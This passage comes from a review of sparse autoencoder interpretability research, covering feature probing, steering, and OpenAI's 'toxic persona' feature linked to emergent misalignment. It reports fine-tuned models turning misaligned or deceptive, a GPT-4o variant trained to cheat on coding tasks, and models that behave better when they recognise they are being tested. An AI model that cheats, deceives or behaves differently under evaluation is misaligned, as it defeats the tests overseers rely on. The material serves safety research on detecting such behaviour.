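Choosing features by their labels sometimes helped. Kantamneni and colleagues took tasks on which an eight-feature probe had performed poorly when the inputs changed, and had a language model rank the features by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, which suggests that some of the failures came from features that were only accidentally related to the task.

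### Why DeepMind moved away from SAEs

After these results, the DeepMind team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs are not useless but are unlikely to transform interpretability, and that the field had probably invested too much in them.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said the harmful-intent test was only one of his reasons. Other attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, had also failed. Researchers kept finding faults in SAEs, including absorption, missing features and features that fail to fire. To him, the few successes either seemed narrow and contrived or involved discovering something. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses for them should be easier to find.

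Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks probing was a poor test of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE with a clear feature for every concept might not beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. He thinks the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, and that its result would be weak evidence about SAEs in particular. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and write that in hindsight they are unsure whether an ideal SAE should have beaten the probe. Nanda replied that a narrow loss would not have bothered him, but that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept.

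Marks sees more promise in cases where nobody can collect data that separate the wanted behaviour from the unwanted. His example is the profession classifier that relies on gender. A person can read the feature labels and remove the gender features without any examples labelled by gender. He accepts that the example is less convincing than it once was, since simply deleting gendered words from the text also works well.

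Marks's objection seems right about what the experiment can prove, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a monitor for harmful requests, because a linear probe is easier to build and works better.

### What failed detection means for steering

These probing experiments tested the encoder and did not change any model's behaviour. Steering uses the decoder direction, and AxBench had already shown that a direction can detect a concept well but steer badly. So DeepMind's result is no evidence that subtracting a feature's direction would fail to reduce harmful answers.

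Poor detection matters if the intervention depends on it, as when a system ablates a feature or steers only when the feature fires. But the detector and the steering direction can come from different methods. A linear probe could serve as the separate classifier that O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

A feature that steers behaviour well may still detect it poorly. The toxic persona feature perfectly separated OpenAI's misaligned models from its aligned ones, but the test compared activations averaged over many tokens, so a feature could pass while missing many individual cases.

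### Discovering concepts or acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, offer an explanation for why SAEs have done well on some tasks and badly on others. SAEs did worse than other methods when researchers started with a concept and had to detect or produce it, as in probing and AxBench, but did well when the researchers were looking for concepts they didn't already have. For example, Movva and another team trained an SAE on representations of news headlines, picked out the features that predicted how much attention a headline got, and used the features' labels as hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried.

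The argument is that an unreliable feature does less harm when it is used to suggest a hypothesis than when it is used for detection or steering. If a feature suggests that headlines about protest attract readers, someone can test this by labelling the headlines directly, without using the feature again. The test works even if the feature missed half the relevant headlines. Detection and steering rely on the feature itself to produce the result, so every fault in it makes the result worse.

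Peng and colleagues don't rule out using SAEs to act on known concepts, and they cite the feature selection by Arad and colleagues as a sign of progress. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider acting on known concepts, including steering, the more important problem.

The persona work fits the first half of this account well. OpenAI's researchers knew that the model was misaligned but did not know that fictional villains and sarcasm were involved. They got that idea from the SAE, and they report making faster progress with it than with simpler methods. But they then steered with the features they had found, so discovery and action weren't separate. The steering served mainly as the check Peng and colleagues have in mind, a test of whether the persona caused the behaviour. It also controlled the behaviour, which their distinction doesn't rule out but gives little reason to expect.

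Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the discovery was easier than a real investigation would be. The bad behaviour was already known and easy to provoke, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. They also ranked features using the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, so someone reading the labels might have noticed them. Confirming that they caused misalignment would have required a test for misalignment.

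### Would a difference vector have done as well?

The steering alone probably didn't require an SAE. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment, published at about the same time as their own, in which Soligo and colleagues instead built a difference-in-means vector from a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the vector made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models better behaved.

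*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied steering in Qwen2.5 14B, again without an SAE. Nadaf ran the original model on the same response twice, after prompts that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful, so any difference in activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf then extracted a few directions that captured most of this difference. Adding them to the original model's activations produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. Removing them throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data.

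These percentages can't be compared directly with those from Vetter and colleagues because the models, questions and judges differ. A proper comparison would steer one model with both kinds of direction, under the same limit on incoherence, and measure the effect on its other abilities. Until someone runs it, we know from the persona results that features can control misalignment, but not whether they are needed to do so.

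The case for using the SAE as a warning system is stronger. Soligo and colleagues needed misaligned answers to build their vector, so they had to know about the problem first. OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only once bad data made up 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

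Even here, the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. Once someone knows to look for a toxic persona, a difference vector built from examples of such characters might be as useful a warning sign as the feature.

### What laboratories do now

OpenAI's researchers propose using features to detect unexpected misalignment early and to guide the search for it. They also advise developers to check the training data carefully, especially near the end of training.

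Google DeepMind lowered its priority for SAE research but still went on to release SAEs for Gemma 3, which include the strongest steering feature that Vetter and colleagues found. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the team's new approach of judging methods by testable tasks connected to safety problems in current models. One example that influenced him was Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so such research helps show how far a safety test can be trusted.

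In these examples, laboratories use a model's internals to investigate the model or to check a safety test. Golden Gate Claude is still the best-known case of a laboratory offering the public a model steered by a feature.
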